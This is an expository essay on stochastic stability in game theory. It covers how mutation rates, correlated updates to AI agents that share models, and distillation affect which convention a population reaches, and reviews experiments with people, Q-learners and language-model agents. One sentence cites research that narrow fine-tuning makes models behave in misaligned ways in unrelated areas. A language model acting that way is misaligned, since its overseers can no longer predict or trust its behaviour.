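Small steps can shorten the wait even if everyone can meet everyone. Norman (2006), in *Rapid Evolution under Inertia*, showed that switching costs can create the resting places that make such steps possible. Suppose an agent in the stag hunt changes strategy only if the gain exceeds 0.2. When between 70% and 80% of the population hunts stag, the payoff difference is 0.2 or less, so agents change only by mutation. Twenty simultaneous mutations are then enough to take 100 agents from all-Stag to a resting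 place, and later mutations can move them the rest of the way out of the convention. With a mutation rate of 10%, the wait falls from 240,000 periods to about 500. Agents who are reluctant to change thus abandon the convention sooner, provided switching costs do not also make mutations much rarer.

A different reply is to stop assuming that noise vanishes. Suppose each agent in an all-Stag population looks at three random others and hunts hare if any of them does. If 1% of agents also mutate in every round, hare hunters make up about 4% of the population after two rounds, 12% after three, and more than half after five. These percentages are the same for a thousand agents or a million. Gabriel Kreindler and Young call selection "fast" when the number of revisions per agent needed for a new action to reach half the population stays bounded as the population grows. *Sampling logit equilibrium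 and endogenous payoff distortion* reports their theorem that, at a fixed noise level and with samples of at least three, selection is fast if the new action's payoff advantage is large enough.

When noise does not vanish, mutation counts alone cannot identify the convention in which a population spends the most time in the long run. *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games* (Azomahou and Opolot, 2014) therefore defines stability for a given level of mistakes. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018) gives examples in which a population moves from one equilibrium to another as noise decreases or the number of players grows.

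The stag hunt with rabbits also changes in this way. Suppose a mutant is equally likely to adopt either of the two strategies it was not using. Every mutation in an all-Stag population then produces a hare or rabbit hunter, but only half of the mutations among hare and rabbit hunters produce a stag hunter. At a mutation rate of 10%, this imbalance outweighs Stag's small lead of 53 mutations to 49, and Stag's long-run share is about 2 in 10 billion. Stag prevails only at rates below about 0.02%, where the population would take more than 10¹⁶⁰ periods to move from one convention to the other.

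## How do retraining and copying differ from random mutation?

Stochastic stability theory usually assumes that mutations are rare, that each agent mutates independently, and that the chance of a mutation does not depend on which convention the population follows. Retraining and copying can violate all three assumptions. Developers may change a model often, one change can reach every agent that runs on the model, and developers may make a change because of the convention the agents follow.

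### Frequent mutation

Suppose agents copy one another as in the replicator equation, and each agent also switches to the other strategy at random at a rate μ. In the stag hunt, the share x of stag hunters then changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3) + μ(1 − 2x)

The first term is the replicator equation. The second is the flow of hare hunters who switch to Stag, μ(1 − x), minus the flow of stag hunters who switch to Hare, μx. Mutation therefore pulls every population towards an even split. When most agents hunt stag, copying works against this pull, and the population settles where the two cancel out. The table gives the share of stag hunters in each resting state and at the turning point between them:

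| μ | Mostly-Stag state | Turning point | Mostly-Hare state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 75.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 93.8% | 79.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.07 | 89.1% | 83.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.08 | none | none | 2.7% |

The mostly-Stag state and the turning point meet at 86% stag hunters when μ reaches about 0.074. Above that rate neither exists, and every population ends up hunting mostly hare. A mostly-Hare state exists at every mutation rate. When nobody hunts stag, mutation adds stag hunters. At an even split, mutation has no net effect and copying reduces the share of stag hunters, so that share must settle somewhere between zero and half.

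Under the copying rule that Fontanari analysed, each agent has three chances to revise its strategy per unit of time. A rate of 0.074 therefore means that agents switch at random on only about 2.5% of those chances, which is enough to make the mostly-Stag state disappear.

Basin size gives little warning that the mostly-Stag state is about to disappear. That state's basin contains every population above the turning point, and it shrinks only from 25% to 14% of all states before it vanishes. The distance between the resting state and the turning point is a better guide, since it falls from 25 percentage points to 14 at μ = 0.05 and to 6 at μ = 0.07. Even above the threshold, the decline can be hard to notice. At μ = 0.08, a population that starts with everyone hunting stag takes about 70 revisions per agent to fall to an even split, and for more than half of that time, between 90% and 82%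 of agents still hunt stag.

Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok (2005), in *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space*, give the replicator equation with mutation for any game with two strategies. In their example, two agents who choose the same strategy earn 2 each with one strategy and 1 each with the other, and agents who fail to match earn nothing. The convention that pays 1 has the smaller basin, and it disappears at a mutation rate of about 0.11. Above that rate, every population moves to the better convention. If the basins are equal, neither convention survives frequent mutation. For a game in which matching pays 1 and failing to match pays b, *Markovian Switching of Mutation Rates in Evolutionary Network Dynamics* (2020) gives a critical rate of (1 − b)/4, above which every population ends up evenly split.

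Frequent mutation can also help cooperation in repeated games. Among strategies that remember one round, high levels of cooperation normally evolve only if the benefit of cooperating is more than twice its cost. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* reports that intermediate mutation rates can produce high levels of cooperation even when the benefit is smaller than that.

The equation describes a small, steady flow of mutants, which is what independent changes produce in a very large population. Random shocks to the whole population have a different effect. In a related model that Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok discuss, noise pushes x up or down at random, and at any noise level the population is still most likely to be at or near one of the two conventions. Updates that reach many agents at once are also shocks to the whole population, but they can be much larger.

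### Updates that change many agents at once

In the earlier calculation for the stag hunt, 100 agents each mutated independently with probability 0.1. Suppose instead that the agents run on five models, with 20 agents on each, and that each model has a 0.1 probability per round of receiving an update that switches all its agents. Ten agents still switch per round on average, but they now switch in blocks of 20.

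Leaving Stag takes at least 26 switches, so at least two models must switch in the same round. The probability is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 8.1%

Leaving Hare takes at least 76 switches, so at least four models must switch together. The probability is

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.046%

All-Stag now lasts 12 rounds on average instead of 240,000, and all-Hare lasts about 2,200 instead of 10⁵⁴. Hare keeps its advantage, but Stag's long-run share rises from practically nothing to 0.6%. The next table shows how the result changes if the same 100 agents are divided equally among a different number of models:

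| Number of models | Chance of leaving Stag | Chance of leaving Hare | Stag's long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.00004% | 0.0005% |

With a single model, neither invasion barriers nor basin sizes matter, because one update moves everyone.

Adding agents does not make Stag more stable if the number of models stays the same. A thousand agents running on five models leave Stag as often as a hundred do, whereas a thousand independent agents would take about 10⁴² rounds to leave. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) derives a similar result for language-model agents in financial markets, where errors that agents share through a common model do not average out as the population grows.

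The calculation assumes that the population recovers fully from one update before the next. After a single model switches, 80% of the agents still hunt stag, but that share must reach about 95% before the convention can survive another such update. With Fontanari's copying rule, that recovery takes between nine and ten revisions per agent, so two updates can end the convention even if they don't coincide. In this model, operators could reduce the risk by spacing updates further apart or by moving agents to a new version a few at a time.

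Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, could link models that appear to be separate. Suppose developers retrain two of the five models on the outputs of a third after each of its updates, and both inherit its changes. Sixty agents then switch together. The chance of leaving Stag rises to 11% and the chance of leaving Hare to 1.9%, about 40 times the figure for five separate models. This example assumes the two models inherit the changes perfectly, but distillation may not achieve that. The new model learns only from the outputs in its training data, so it could cooperate just as its source does but respond differently to a defector, as an imitator of tit for tat could.

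*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls it the "status quo" for all the agents in a system to use the same base model, because building different agents takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardisation. This judgement is plausible, but it is not a count of how many deployed agents share a model.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that copies of a model make similar choices. They gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When they rewarded pairs for giving the same answer, two copies of one model agreed 72% of the time, while two people agreed 31% of the time. When they rewarded different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time, while people agreed only 4% of the time. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies did,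 but more often than people. Making the models' output more random reduced agreement but did not eliminate the difference between models and people.

Ballestero and colleagues measured how similar the agents' choices are at one time, so we can only infer that an update would also change the copies' behaviour in the same way. This inference is reasonable for agents in similar situations with similar instructions, but copies with different instructions or memories could respond differently to the same update.

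The outcome may also differ if agents switch together because they all gain. Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, gives profitable joint moves more weight than unprofitable individual ones. For two-player games, this weighting ranks conventions by efficiency first and uses risk dominance only to break ties, so Stag would prevail over Hare. An operator makes this kind of joint move when moving a group of agents to Stag because they would all earn more, but not when an update changes their behaviour as a side effect.

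### Mutation rates that depend on the convention

Mutation counting also assumes that agents are about as likely to mutate at one convention as at another. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that without this assumption any strict convention can be the long-run convention, even as all mutation rates go to zero. With the right rates, the population can also divide its time between the conventions in any proportion.

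In their example, a large population leaves the higher-payoff convention only if at least 40% of its agents mutate, and the lower-payoff convention only if at least 60% do. With equal mutation rates, the lower-payoff convention prevails because it is harder to leave. But suppose the mutation rate is ε near the lower-payoff convention and εᵃ near the higher-payoff one. In a population of N agents, the chance of leaving the higher-payoff convention is then roughly proportional to ε^(0.4aN), and the chance of leaving the lower-payoff one to ε^(0.6N). If a is above 3/2, the higher-payoff convention is harder to leave, so it prevails.

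In the stag hunt with 100 agents, the corresponding threshold for a is 76/26, or about 2.9. If agents mutate independently with probability 10% at all-Hare and 0.1% at all-Stag, the two conventions last about equally long. Halving the rate at all-Stag to 0.05% multiplies the time the population stays there by about 65 million.

Making mutation rarer at one convention by a constant factor does not change which convention is stochastically stable. For example, if the mutation rate is 0.1% at all-Stag and 10% at all-Hare, the two conventions last equally long. If both rates are halved, the ratio between them stays the same, but all-Hare lasts about 300 trillion times as long as all-Stag. To change the result in the limit, the ratio has to keep growing as the rates fall. For a population with a known mutation rate, however, a constant factor can still have a large effect.

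Bergin and Lipman give several reasons why mutation rates might vary. Agents who experiment to earn more have less reason to do so when they already earn a lot, and agents may make more errors in complicated situations. Because these explanations imply different rates, Bergin and Lipman conclude that using mutations to predict which convention prevails requires a model of why mutations occur.

van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, responded with a model in which mutations are mistakes that agents can make rarer through effort. Eliminating mistakes entirely would take unlimited effort, so agents try harder when a mistake would lower their payoff more. With one effort function that they use as an example, the chance of a mistake is δ/(δ + L), where L is the expected loss and δ is the importance of effort relative to payoffs. Suppose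 an agent who makes a mistake in the stag hunt is equally likely to play either strategy. The expected loss is then 0.5 at all-Stag and 1.5 at all-Hare. For δ = 0.01, the chance of a mistake is 2.0% at all-Stag and 0.7% at all-Hare.

As δ goes to zero, mistakes become three times as common at all-Stag as at all-Hare. Because that ratio stays bounded, Hare remains stochastically stable, and its basin is "deeper" as well as larger. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result comes from assuming that agents focus on payoff losses, not from the cost of control. The reply therefore does not cover agents who change strategy because they are dissatisfied with their payoffs. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi reach the same outcome in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* for agents who interact only with neighbours. For any given pattern of mutation rates, the risk-dominant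 convention prevails once the population is large enough.

Which of these models fits retraining depends on why developers retrain. If they mainly update agents that earn little, agents will change more often at all-Hare than at all-Stag. In the five-model population, if a model's chance of switching in a given round is 10% at all-Hare and 0.5% at all-Stag, Stag's long-run share rises from 0.6% to 65%. If training instead corrects the departures from the convention that lower an agent's payoff most, it will favour Hare, because a lone agent loses more by leaving Hare than by leaving Stag.

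Developers can also retrain agents towards a particular strategy. In the replicator equation, this replaces random switching with a flow in one direction. If retraining only moves agents from Stag to Hare, the mostly-Stag state disappears once agents switch this way on about 2% of their chances to revise. If it only moves them from Hare to Stag, the mostly-Hare state disappears at about 19%. Moving a population to cooperation therefore takes much more retraining than moving it away, but the retraining can stop once more than 75% hunt stag, because copying will then spread Stag to the remaining agents.

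### Which strategies a change can produce

García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, studied finite populations with very rare mutation. With two strategies, a convention's long-run share depends on both how often mutation produces its strategy and how likely a single mutant is to take over. In the earlier example with 100 agents and weak selection, Stag would have the larger long-run share if hare hunters mutated more than 2.7 times as often as stag hunters. The mutation bias needed to reverse an outcome grows exponentially with the strength of selection.

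Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with eight strategies. Each strategy has three instructions: what to do in the first round, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. In one version of the model, a mutant is equally likely to adopt any of the other seven strategies. Tit-for-tat is the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and always-defect leads only when selection is very strong. In the other version, a mutation changes just one instruction. Always-defect overtakes tit-for-tat at a much lower selection strength, and the population cooperates less in the long run.

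The likely reason, judging from the list of strategies, is that changing one instruction at a time makes the route back to cooperation longer while the route out stays short. A defector cannot become a tit-for-tat player in one change. It first has to become a suspicious tit-for-tat player, or one that cooperates in the first round and defects from then on. But a tit-for-tat player is one change away from always cooperating, and an unconditional cooperator is one change away from a strategy that exploits other unconditional cooperators. That strategy cooperates first and then does the opposite of its partner's last move, so it defects for as long as its partner cooperates.

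Stewart and Plotkin found a similar effect in *The evolvability of cooperation under local and non-local mutations*. Among strategies that remember one round, mutual cooperation is harder to evolve if mutations make only small changes. García and Traulsen also examined a public goods game, in which agents can contribute to a common fund, take a share without contributing, or stay out. If agents who stay out are equally likely to adopt any other strategy, strong selection leads mostly to populations of contributors who punish those who don't contribute. If agents who stay out rarely try joining, larger populations can spend most of their time outside the game.

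Editing one line of an agent's instructions might resemble a one-instruction mutation in this model, but retraining can have broader effects. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites research showing that training a model on a narrow task can produce misaligned behaviour in unrelated areas. The result for one-instruction mutations therefore may not apply to retrained agents.

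### How behaviour in games changes between model versions

Affonso tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games. They played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, models from the same product line cooperated at very different rates:

| Product line | Earliest version | Next version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
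| OpenAI Mini | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1) | 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI Nano | 15.1% (GPT-4.1) | 1.5% (GPT-5) | – |
| Google Flash | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

The paper reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's generations, but this compares a Mini model with a later Nano model. Within the Mini line, cooperation still fell by 44 percentage points. Model size also seems to matter, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

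Other updates changed behaviour very little. Anthropic's four most capable models in the study each cooperated 69.0% to 71.5% of the time. In the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 56.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 56.9%. Across the 25 models, scores in coordination games varied much less than cooperation did, so an update that changes behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma may not change it in a game where agents gain by matching.

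Affonso measured differences between models under fixed prompts, so the effect of an update on a working population has to be inferred. It may be smaller than in the five-model calculation, where every agent on a model switches completely. If 20 of 100 agents moved from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5 Mini and behaved as they did in these tests, the population's average cooperation rate would fall by about 6 percentage points. That drop might end a convention, depending on how close the population is to a turning point and how the other agents respond.

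Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found more continuity between versions, using a different method. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a simulation of twelve agents then ran until one type took over. When the three types started in equal numbers, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 4% with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cooperative strategies took over in 49% of runs with each model.

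This continuity does not hold for every starting population. When eight of the twelve agents were aggressive at the start, aggressive strategies took over in 12% of runs with the newer Claude model and 36% with the older one. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 22% with GPT-5.4 Mini and 66% with ChatGPT-4o. The older models' results come from an earlier study that probably used only 100 runs per condition, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A developer who compared the two Claude models only from an even start would have found almost no difference.

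## Does basin size predict cooperation by people and reinforcement learners?

Laboratory experiments can directly test whether basin size predicts cooperation, because groups of people start with a mix of strategies and change their behaviour over many games. Economists usually study the repeated prisoner's dilemma this way, and they measure the basin of always defect when grim is the only other strategy.

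### The basin of always defect

The calculation is easier with average payoffs per round, found by multiplying each expected total by 1 − δ. Two grim players each average R, and two defectors each average P. When a defector meets a grim player, the defector earns T once and P afterwards, and so averages (1 − δ)T + δP. The grim player averages (1 − δ)S + δP.

A lone defector among grim players therefore loses R − (1 − δ)T − δP, and a lone grim player among defectors loses (1 − δ)(P − S). The basin size of always defect, written p*, is the grim player's loss divided by the sum of the two losses:

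p* = (1 − δ)(P − S) / [(1 − δ)(P − S) + R − (1 − δ)T − δP]

Always defect takes over if the share of grim players starts below p*. For R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1 and δ = 0.75, p* is 0.25/(0.25 + 1.25), or one sixth. If a lone defector among grim players gains, cooperation is not an equilibrium and the basin of always defect is 100%. Tit for tat has the same p* as grim because it makes the same moves against itself and against always defect.

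The formula includes S, the payoff of a cooperator whose partner defects. S does not affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium, because a player who expects the partner to cooperate does not expect to receive S. Comparing games that differ mainly in S can therefore show whether basin size predicts anything that the equilibrium condition does not.

### What people learn to do

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play for money. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the match would continue, and after each match the students changed partners. They played between 23 and 77 matches each. The payoffs were always T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and δ was 0.5 or 0.75. That made six treatments, with three sessions of each. The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in the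 first round of a match:

| δ | R | Basin of always defect | Cooperation in the first match | Cooperation over all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 100% | 34% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Cooperation in the first match is only weakly related to the size of the basin of always defect. Over all matches, cooperation rises as this basin shrinks, except that it is higher in the treatment with a basin of 81% than in the one with a basin of 72%.

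Cooperation is an equilibrium in every treatment except the one in the top row, but that alone did not lead students to cooperate. In the two treatments where it is an equilibrium but always defect has the larger basin, cooperation fell from 31% in matches that began in the first ten rounds of a session to 22% in matches that began after 110 rounds. Where grim has the larger basin, cooperation rose from 47% to 71%, although it was lower in the last match than in the first in three of the nine sessions.

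Basin size also predicted cooperation better than the margin by which δ exceeds the minimum needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium. The students' cooperation rate was 39% with R = 48 and δ = 0.5, and 61% with R = 40 and δ = 0.75. The basins of 38% and 27% imply this order. The margins imply the opposite order, because δ exceeds its minimum of 0.08 by 0.42 in the first game and its minimum of 0.4 by only 0.35 in the second. When Dal Bó and Fréchette used basin size to predict each student's opening move in the last match, adding whether cooperation was an equilibrium or risk dominant did not significantly improve the prediction.

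A stricter check compares the share of students who cooperated in the first match with p*. Cooperation should have grown if that share was above p* and shrunk if it was below. This holds in five of the six treatments. The exception is R = 48 with δ = 0.5, where 57% cooperated in the first match, well above the p* of 38%, but only 39% did over all matches.

Longer sessions would probably not have changed cooperation much in this treatment. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated sessions of up to 1,000 matches. Cooperation stayed around 40%, close to p*, while it reached almost 100% with R = 48 and δ = 0.75. Under the replicator dynamics, a population could not stay near p* for long. But the simulated students chose with some randomness, and some always opened with the same move, as some real students had.

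### Pooled experiments and rival predictors

In a later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Nearly three quarters of the subjects came from studies that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both had co-authored, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

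The effect of δ on cooperation grows with experience. In a typical game, the survey's estimates imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first match and by 61 points in the fifteenth. In early experiments, people played only one match per treatment, so the results suggested that repetition hardly matters.

By the seventh match, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round when cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it was not. The 49% averages over very different games. Two of them have δ = 0.875, and cooperation is easily an equilibrium in both. On a scale where mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1, the gain from defecting against a cooperator is also similar, one third in the first game and one half in the second. But a cooperator whose partner defects loses one third in the first game and 3.5 in the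 second. The basin of always defect is 5% in the first game, where cooperation was 86%, and 35% in the second, where cooperation was about a third.

When the basin of always defect contains more than half the states, cooperation is about as rare as in games played only once, and the basin's exact size matters little. When it contains less than half, cooperation increases as the basin shrinks, but becomes common only when the basin is very small.

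Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell from their survey whether basin size predicts cooperation better than another measure, how far δ exceeds the level that makes grim risk dominant, because the two measures had a correlation of −0.92 in the games that experimenters had chosen. Dal Bó and Fréchette preferred basin size on theoretical grounds.

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, changed the basin in a new way, by adding players. Suppose that a player benefits from cooperating only if everyone else in the group cooperates too, and that with a single partner, cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner plays grim with a probability above p* = 1/6. With three partners who each play grim with probability p, cooperation is worthwhile only if p³ is above 1/6, so p must be above about 55%. Each player is now much less certain that the others will all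 cooperate, but a group that already cooperates has as much reason to continue as before.

The extended measure still predicted when groups would cooperate, except when the experimenters gave players an explicit way to coordinate. Basin size therefore seems to matter because people are unsure what others will do. If so, it may be a poor predictor of cooperation among agents that can reach an agreement before they play.

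People's uncertainty also depends on their recent experience. In the pooled data, a subject was 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if the previous partner had done so, even though the next partner was usually someone else. If a group starts near p*, a few early encounters can therefore determine whether it moves toward cooperation or defection. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder assume that experience affects only how people open a match. Their simple model predicts cooperation in new data at least as well as more complicated models and machine-learning algorithms.

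### How a Q-learner learns

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns by trial to estimate how much each action will earn in the long run in each situation. It keeps these estimates in a table. If the agent remembers one round, there are four situations (one for each combination of the two players' last moves) and two actions, so the table has eight entries. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes explores by choosing at random.

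After each round, the agent updates the entry for the action it took. It adds the payoff it received to δ times its best estimate for the new situation, then moves the old entry part of the way towards that sum. The learning rate is the fraction of the distance it moves.

Suppose R = 40, δ = 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.15. After a round of mutual cooperation, the agent estimates that cooperating again is worth 300, which is more than its estimate for defecting, so it cooperates. Its partner does too. The payoff plus the discounted estimate is 40 + 0.9 × 300 = 310, so the estimate rises by 15% of the difference, to 301.5. If both keep cooperating, the estimate approaches 400, the true value of permanent cooperation.

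The agent needs no information about the payoff table or its partner's strategy. But its partner is also learning, so the agent's estimates may become inaccurate.

### A frontier between cooperation and defection

In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) simulated pairs of Q-learners that remember one round. Schaefer ran 100 games of a million rounds for each of 150,000 combinations of payoffs, δ, learning rate and exploration rate. A pair counted as cooperative if it returned to cooperation after mutual defection and neither agent was exploited more than half the time. Pairs of grim players did not count, because they never recover from a defection.

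To predict where cooperation begins, Schaefer pictured the replicator dynamics of grim and always defect as a landscape, with a valley at each convention and a ridge between them at p*. Basin size is the horizontal distance from a valley to the ridge. Schaefer instead used each valley's depth below the ridge, which in physics would determine how much kinetic energy a ball gains by rolling down. Dividing the depth of the cooperative valley by the depth of the other gives

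(1 − p*)³(1 + p*) / [p*³(2 − p*)]

When p* is one sixth, the cooperative valley is five times as wide as the other and about 80 times as deep. In the simulations, cooperative pairs started to appear when this ratio reached δ/(1 − δ) times a correction for the learning and exploration rates. This boundary was sharp when cooperation was easily an equilibrium, but blurred when cooperation was barely an equilibrium.

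Schaefer presents this ratio as a better predictor than basin size because it fits the simulated frontier more closely than a fixed basin size of 50% does. But the ratio depends only on p*, so the frontier is itself a limit on basin size that gets stricter as δ rises. Without the correction, the basin of always defect has to be below 50% at δ = 0.5, 40% at δ = 0.75, 31% at δ = 0.9 and 25% at δ = 0.95. If the learning and exploration rates are both 5%, the correction multiplies the required ratio by about 17 and lowers the limit at δ = 0.75 from 40% to 19%.

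Schaefer then compared the Q-learners with the people in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, using the 24 treatments in which cooperation is an equilibrium. The uncorrected frontier and the 50% rule give different predictions for only one of them, the game with δ = 0.875 and the large loss for an exploited cooperator. Its basin of 35% is below 50% but above the frontier's limit of 33%. Most people defected in that game, as the frontier predicts, but one treatment is not enough to show which rule is better.

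The correlation between people's cooperation rates and those of Q-learners under similar conditions was highest around the seventh match and stayed above 0.80 after that. Schaefer matched each treatment to the simulations closest to it in the depth ratio and in how easily cooperation could be sustained as an equilibrium, rather than to simulations of the same game. The high correlation therefore means that cooperation varies with these two quantities in a similar way for people and Q-learners, but not that the two groups have equal cooperation rates.

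### People and Q-learners in the same games

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, did compare the two in the same games. They used Dal Bó and Fréchette's payoffs with four values of δ, and ran new experiments with 240 people for the four treatments that lacked data. For each treatment they also trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners, usually until neither agent's preferred actions had changed for 100 million rounds, and then recorded 1,000 rounds of play. These are the average cooperation rates, in order of basin size:

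| δ | R | Basin of always defect | People | Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 72% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 38% | 45% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 22% | 36% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | 68% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 10% | 52% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 9% | 80% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 48 | 6% | 89% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 5% | 83% | 55% |
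| 0.95 | 48 | 3% | 88% | 60% |

People and Q-learners both cooperate more as the basin of always defect shrinks, but Q-learners need a much smaller basin before they cooperate at all. People also cooperate less than basin size suggests when R is 32. With δ = 0.9, for example, 36% cooperated, compared with 45% in a game where the basin is nearly twice as large. A low reward for cooperating seems to discourage people more than its effect on p* would predict.

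The amount of exploration affects how small the basin of always defect must be for learners to cooperate. In the runs shown here, learners would have tried each action in each situation about 20 times through random exploration alone. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000, cooperation with R = 40 and δ = 0.95 rose from 55% to 85%, slightly above the human rate. But with R = 40 and δ = 0.9, it fell from 39% to 20%, even though the basin of always defect is only 9% at those values.

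The learners in the main runs hardly ever used grim, the strategy used to calculate the basin. Many learned win-stay lose-shift. Others learned what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is one reason cooperation at R = 48 drops when δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

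In those runs, each agent learned with a single partner. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched agents within groups of ten, as in the experiments with people, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Grim then became the main cooperative strategy. Rematched groups are closer to a population of agents, so this result suggests that studies of isolated pairs overstate how easily cooperation develops in a population.

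The theory of grim and always defect does not account for some of what Q-learners do. Dolgopolov shows that Q-learners with no memory can settle on outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. These agents cannot respond to a partner's last move, so they cannot play grim, and a basin calculated from payoffs alone would predict only defection. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, attribute cooperation among Q-learners partly to the randomness of learning itself.

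Kasberger and colleagues leave open whether agents that store their estimates in a neural network instead of a table would cooperate at rates closer to those of humans. They cite work by Matthias Hettich in which pricing algorithms that used neural networks reached outcomes similar to those of ordinary Q-learners.

People also respond to the kind of agent they face. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play online against learning algorithms that either imitated people or maximised profit. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when they faced the profit-maximising algorithms.

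### Basin size or invasion barrier?

None of these results shows whether basin size or resistance to invasion is the better predictor of cooperation, because the two measures are equal when there are only two strategies. Here, p* is both the basin size of always defect and the largest share of grim players that always defect can drive out.

Students began with a mixture of cooperation and defection, and Q-learners began with no settled strategy, so the results are mostly about how a group arrives at a convention. None of the experiments added a few defectors to a group that had cooperated for a long time, which is roughly the kind of test Dal Bó and Pujals proposed for win-stay lose-shift.

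The success of p* suggests that it summarises the incentives well, by comparing what a cooperator risks against a defector with what a defector gives up against a cooperator. It should not be read as the share of starting states that lead to defection in the games people and Q-learners actually played, because both could use many other strategies and the true basins depend on all of them. Grim, for example, has no uniformly large basin once forgiving rivals are available and players make mistakes.

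An experiment would need at least three strategies to separate the two measures. The stag hunt with rabbits described earlier would be a simple choice, because adding rabbits cuts Stag's basin size from 52% to 27% but leaves its invasion barrier unchanged. If people hunted stag less often when rabbits were an option, basin size would have predicted a drop that the barrier did not. The experimenter would also have to record first choices, because having more safe options might lead more people to start with a safe one.

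## What do experiments with language-model agents show about conventions?

Experiments with language-model agents can separately test which convention a population reaches and how hard a convention is to overturn. An agent's memory of earlier rounds is text in its prompt, so an experimenter can start one population with no history and another with a history of everyone following a convention. Other experiments let successful strategies spread by copying and record which ones take over.

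### Reaching and overturning a convention

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran both tests with the naming game. Two randomly chosen agents from a population of 24 each pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt contains the rules and its last five interactions but no mention of a wider population, and agents are rewarded only for matching their partner. With ten letters to choose from, populations of all four models tested still settled on a single letter. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached a shared choice.

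The main stability tests used only two names, Q and M. An agent with an empty memory chose each about half the time. For each model, the researchers ran 40 populations that started with empty memories. They also started populations in full agreement on one name and made some agents "committed", meaning they always used the other name.

| Model | Runs that settled on M | Committed share needed to overturn M | Committed share needed to overturn Q |
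|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |

The runs that start with empty memories give evidence about basins, because no convention exists at the start and the agents' own behaviour determines which one the population adopts. They do not measure basin size, because every run starts from the same state. A result of 40 to 0 suggests that this state is well inside M's basin, while a more even split suggests that it is close enough to the boundary for chance to matter among 24 agents.

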